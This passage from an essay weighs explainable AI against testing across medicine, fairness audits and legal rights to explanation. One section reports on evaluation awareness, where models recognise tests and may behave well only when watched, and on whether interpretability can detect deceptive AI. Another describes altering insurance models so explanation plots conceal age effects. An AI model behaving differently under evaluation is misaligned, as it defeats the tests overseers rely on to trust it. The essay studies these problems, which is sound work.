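Medicine has many such tasks, and Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend XAI there in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They answer XAI's medical critics and don't discuss Kozyrkov. They accept that explanations can be wrong, that users misread them, and that explanations can't replace clinical evaluation. But they call the choice between evaluation and explanation a "false dichotomy", because a hospital can have both.

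Their best argument is that explanations can help before a trial, because trials are slow and expensive, and many fail. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something medically implausible, the developers can drop the model before any patient is at risk. An explanation might also suggest which patient characteristics a trial needs to balance between its groups.

This would have worked for the asthma rule. But many surprising medical findings have turned out to be right, so a team that discards every implausible model will lose some good ones. Cinà and colleagues don't estimate how often such screening would be right. It would be safer to treat an implausible explanation as a reason to check further, as the asthma researchers did when they asked how doctors treated these patients.

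Cinà and colleagues also think the type of data matters. If an explanation attributes a prediction to a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. If an explanation highlights part of a scan, the doctor may see a kidney there but can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place.

In all these cases, explanations are most useful for finding faults and much less so for reassuring people. Researchers can check a suspected fault, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their web pages, but a sensible-looking explanation may only mean that the fault lies somewhere else. Unfortunately, developers have more to gain from reassurance. Malizia and Paternò observe that developers currently have little interest in producing explanations that cast doubt on their own systems.

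### Models that can recognise a test

General-purpose models, unlike a model that reads cheques, can often tell when they are being tested, as Konrad and colleagues warned. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass thousands of tests, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit on its failure rate that applied only during tests.

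*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines results that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of safety tests, Anthropic found signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic used interpretability tools for these figures because a model's outputs don't always reveal what it has recognised.

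As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody knows how far to discount the test results. Discarding the affected transcripts wouldn't solve the problem, because the situations most likely to bring out bad behaviour may also be the ones that look most like tests, which would leave only the easy ones.

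Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the related problem that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on tests of their behaviour.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but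 it can't independently check the test results behind that reasoning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" that looking inside a model might help where tests of behaviour can't. He hoped researchers could develop something like a brain scan for AI, and he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He described an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

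Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of hope about ten days later in "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He argued that current tools give an incomplete and partly inaccurate picture of a model, so failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. The planted-fault experiment doesn't remove this doubt, because the teams knew there was something to find. Nanda didn't think testing from the outside would be reliable enough either. He recommended using interpretability alongside tests and monitoring, hoping one method would catch what the others missed.

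## Fairness and the right to reasons

A model can score well on representative data and still be unfair to some of the people it is used to assess. It may fail much more often for one group than for another, which testers can discover by measuring each group separately. A bank or employer may also turn someone down because of the model's output, and that person will want to know why and how to contest the decision, which they can't learn from a good average score. The researchers and lawyers who have pressed these two concerns were not answering Kozyrkov by name, but their arguments bear on her essay.

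### Testing each group

Take the bank whose model read 3,000 cheques without an error. The rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.1%. Now suppose that 60 of those cheques came from customers who learned to write abroad and form their ones and sevens differently. For these customers the bank has only 60 cases:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

The model could be misreading nearly 5% of the group's cheques. The overall result doesn't rule this out, because the group writes only 2% of all cheques, and a 5% error rate there adds just 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate.

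To bring the group's limit down to 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 of the group's cheques. A random sample would need 150,000 cheques to include that many, so it is much cheaper to collect extra cheques from the group and report the result separately. But the bank can only do this for groups it has thought of, and groups shrink quickly when it combines characteristics. If it divides its 3,000 cheques by sex, ten age bands and ten regions, each group has 15 on average, and a perfect score on 15 cheques is compatible with a failure rate of 18%.

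The best-known audit of this kind came out some months before Kozyrkov's essay. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They had no access to the models' inner workings. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and counted the errors for each combination of skin type and gender.

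| System | Error, all faces | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

*Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, found that all three companies had improved. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which match photographs of the same person instead of guessing gender. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others, though some of the most accurate had much smaller differences.

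This is good evidence for Kozyrkov's side. The auditors found the unfairness, measured it and checked the repairs, all without an explanation of how any of the models worked.

Testing is less decisive when people disagree about what counts as unfair. Suppose a lender's model flags applicants who are likely to default, and the lender refuses everyone it flags. In each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, the model flags three-quarters of the people who would default, and 60% of the people it flags would default. By those measures, its results are equal for the two groups. But 400 people in group A would default and only 100 in group B. The model therefore flags 500 people in group A, 200 of them wrongly, and 125 in group B, 50 of them wrongly. Among applicants who would have repaid, the lender refuses 33% in group A (200 of 600) and about 6% in group B (50 of 900).

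Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that such conflicts between reasonable measures of fairness are unavoidable unless the groups have the same underlying rate or the model predicts perfectly. So someone has to choose the measure before the test, as Kozyrkov advises for any standard. A real lender would also have no repayment figures for the people it refused.

### What the law gives a refused applicant

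Suppose a bank refuses loans to 1,000 people, 900 of whom would have defaulted. All 1,000 can learn from the test results that their refusal was probably right, but the 100 who would have repaid can't tell that the bank was wrong about them. If one of them has a file that wrongly lists an unpaid debt, she needs to know that the debt counted against her before she can get the decision changed.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her some help. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or her consent permits such a decision, she can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc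 Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, concluded that the GDPR contained no general right to one, and expected that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle the matter.

The court did so in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, it also gave her a score suggesting her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had found the opposite.

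The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't satisfy this right by handing over a formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible, and it can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If it claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide the dispute.

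The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can produce this kind of explanation by testing the model, without looking inside it. For example, it can raise the income on an application by €5,000, run the model again and report whether the answer changes. Kozyrkov's objection to simplified explanations hardly applies here, because the bank is reporting something the model did.

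Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, which include most credit scoring and recruitment systems. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it.

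It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Article 86 keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended text set out by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also treats that as the date for provisions the amendment didn't postpone.

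But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment delayed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring by name and that the legislators left Article 86 unchanged. Until a court or regulator settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation.

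In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to tell applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 guidance that a lender can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. An agency can withdraw guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation. Federal law has no general requirement that employers give reasons to people they refuse a job.

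### Whether post hoc explanations give the real reasons

A right to reasons is much less useful if the reasons are wrong. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that post hoc explanations often don't show why a model produced its output, and so can't guide the person affected or support legal judgments about the decision.

They compare a post hoc method to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have considered diplomas, and the prisoner could spend a year earning one for nothing. If everyone granted parole that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk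 could have given that as the reason instead.

The comparison is a little unfair to methods such as LIME, which run the black box on altered copies of a case. These methods are more like a clerk who can ask the judge to decide again with the diploma added. Babic and Cohen avoid this problem in their other example, an imagined law school whose neural network admits applicants based on an admission test and a grade average. The explanation approximates the curved boundary between admission and rejection with a straight line. An applicant who scored 175 on the test would conclude from the line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the model requires 3.4.

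LIME would fit a new line near each applicant, which should reduce this error. But Babic and Cohen point out that two rejected applicants who compare their letters may then find that the school has given them contradictory rules.

Babic and Cohen discuss the view of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who thinks the law needs a justification more than a true cause. On this view, a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, even if it doesn't know what drove the model's output. They answer with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never uses that reason against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, so people can discover the discrimination only by comparing many sentences, which is a form of testing by group.

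Babic and Cohen also use Kozyrkov's comparison with human minds against her. They accept that people often don't know why they decided as they did, but they think this excuses only people from giving reasons. Judges can't be required to report motives they have no access to, but a company can choose an interpretable model, which lets anyone read the real reasons for its decisions. This is a good reply wherever such a model exists.

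### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A developer looking for bugs wants the most accurate explanation. A bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use against it, and the bank usually chooses the explanation method.

Bordt and colleagues trained a model on a standard income dataset with 12 features per person, then applied four explanation methods to its prediction for one individual. The methods differed on which features mattered. One version of SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the features, gave the first feature a large share, while DiCE ranked the ninth feature highest. A bank could pick whichever explanation was least awkward. It could also adjust the method's settings, the comparison data or the exact shape of the model's decision boundary,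 and an outsider would struggle to show that it had done anything wrong.

The same problem affects the Court of Justice's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result. A bank could truthfully say that a higher income would have led to approval without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

In a December 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman described a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Bordt's co-authors, and concluded that laws guaranteeing a right to explanation don't address this point. The talk also covered why, even when everyone is honest, a method that credits features one at a time can't fully describe a model that uses them in combination. The description becomes exact only when it includes terms for pairs, triples and so on, up to the largest combination the model uses. For 12 features, that takes 78 terms if the model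 combines at most two at a time, and 4,095 if every combination matters. This supports Kozyrkov's claim that an explanation people can follow has to leave things out.

An organisation can also alter the model itself so that its explanation looks fair. Fei Huang and Giles Hooker describe research of this kind, which they did with a colleague, in an article for Wharton. They studied insurance pricing models and partial dependence plots, a common way to show how a model responds to one feature. To find the plot's value for age 20, the method changes every customer's age to 20, leaves the rest of each record alone and averages the predictions:

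PD(a) = (1/n) × Σ f(a, xᵢ)

Here f is the model, a is the age and xᵢ is everything else in customer i's record. The method therefore includes unlikely or impossible customers, such as a 20-year-old who has been driving for 40 years. An invented example shows how someone could exploit this. Half of an insurer's customers are 20 and have driven for two years, and half are 60 and have driven for 40.

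| Age and driving experience | Original price | Price after alteration | Real customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, two years | €1,000 | €1,000 | Half |
| 20, 40 years | €1,000 | €400 | None |
| 60, two years | €400 | €1,000 | None |
| 60, 40 years | €400 | €400 | Half |

In the original model, the plot shows €1,000 at age 20 and €400 at age 60. After the alteration, it shows the average, €700, at both ages, so age seems to make no difference, even though every real customer pays what they paid before.

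Huang and Hooker report a similar result for a model that predicts insurance claims. The altered model looked neutral on drivers' age, while its predictions for real policyholders barely changed. The study shows that such concealment is possible, but it doesn't show that insurers practise it. A price difference between ages may reflect a real difference in risk, but a regulator who looked only at the plot wouldn't know there was a price difference to justify. Huang and Hooker advise organisations to examine the model's actual outputs for each customer group. In the invented example, this would reveal the gap immediately.

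### Interpretable models and appeals

An interpretable model avoids several of these objections. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that divides the test score by 100 and the grade average by 2, and admits anyone whose total exceeds 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 160 and a grade average of 3.6 has a total of 3.4. She can work out that she needs a test score above 170 or a grade average above 3.8, and the school can't offer her a more convenient reason, because the rule uses only those two numbers.

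They would make interpretable models the default but not require them everywhere, because a rule with 10,000 inputs would be too complex to guide anyone and a black box is sometimes more accurate. They would ask anyone who prefers a black box to show why it suits the task better. They would consider giving up some accuracy in criminal justice. They would also consider it in allocating scarce organs, much as Babic and colleagues proposed for dialysis machines. Nicholson Price, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2025, adds that the problem persists with generative AI, because a user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer but has little reason to trust the reply.

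A readable rule can still be unfair. The law school's rule may favour applicants who can afford a preparation course, and the school has to compare admission rates to find out how much. An organisation may also keep its rule secret, and then the rule's simplicity doesn't help the applicant.

A good appeal procedure relies less on the organisation's honesty if whoever hears the appeal can check the data and rerun the model. The expert in CK's case proposed a similar check, in which Dun & Bradstreet would disclose the data it used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges of data it treated alike. It would also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after, so CK could check the explanation against other people's results. The Court of Justice didn't require the company to give CK all of this, but a regulator or court can demand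 protected information and make the comparison for her.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing explanations is worth much, because an examiner with enough access to do so would usually do better to test the decisions directly. In an individual appeal, the examiner would change the disputed entries in the applicant's file and see how the model responds. Because the examiner chooses the changes, the bank can't direct attention to income and away from the postcode.

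Appeals help only people who complain, and a hurried reviewer may defer to the model. Even a careful reviewer can't determine whether a particular applicant would have repaid. But the reviewer can check whether the file was accurate, whether the bank applied the same rule to everyone and whether the result depended on something the law forbids, and can overturn the decision if any of these checks fails.
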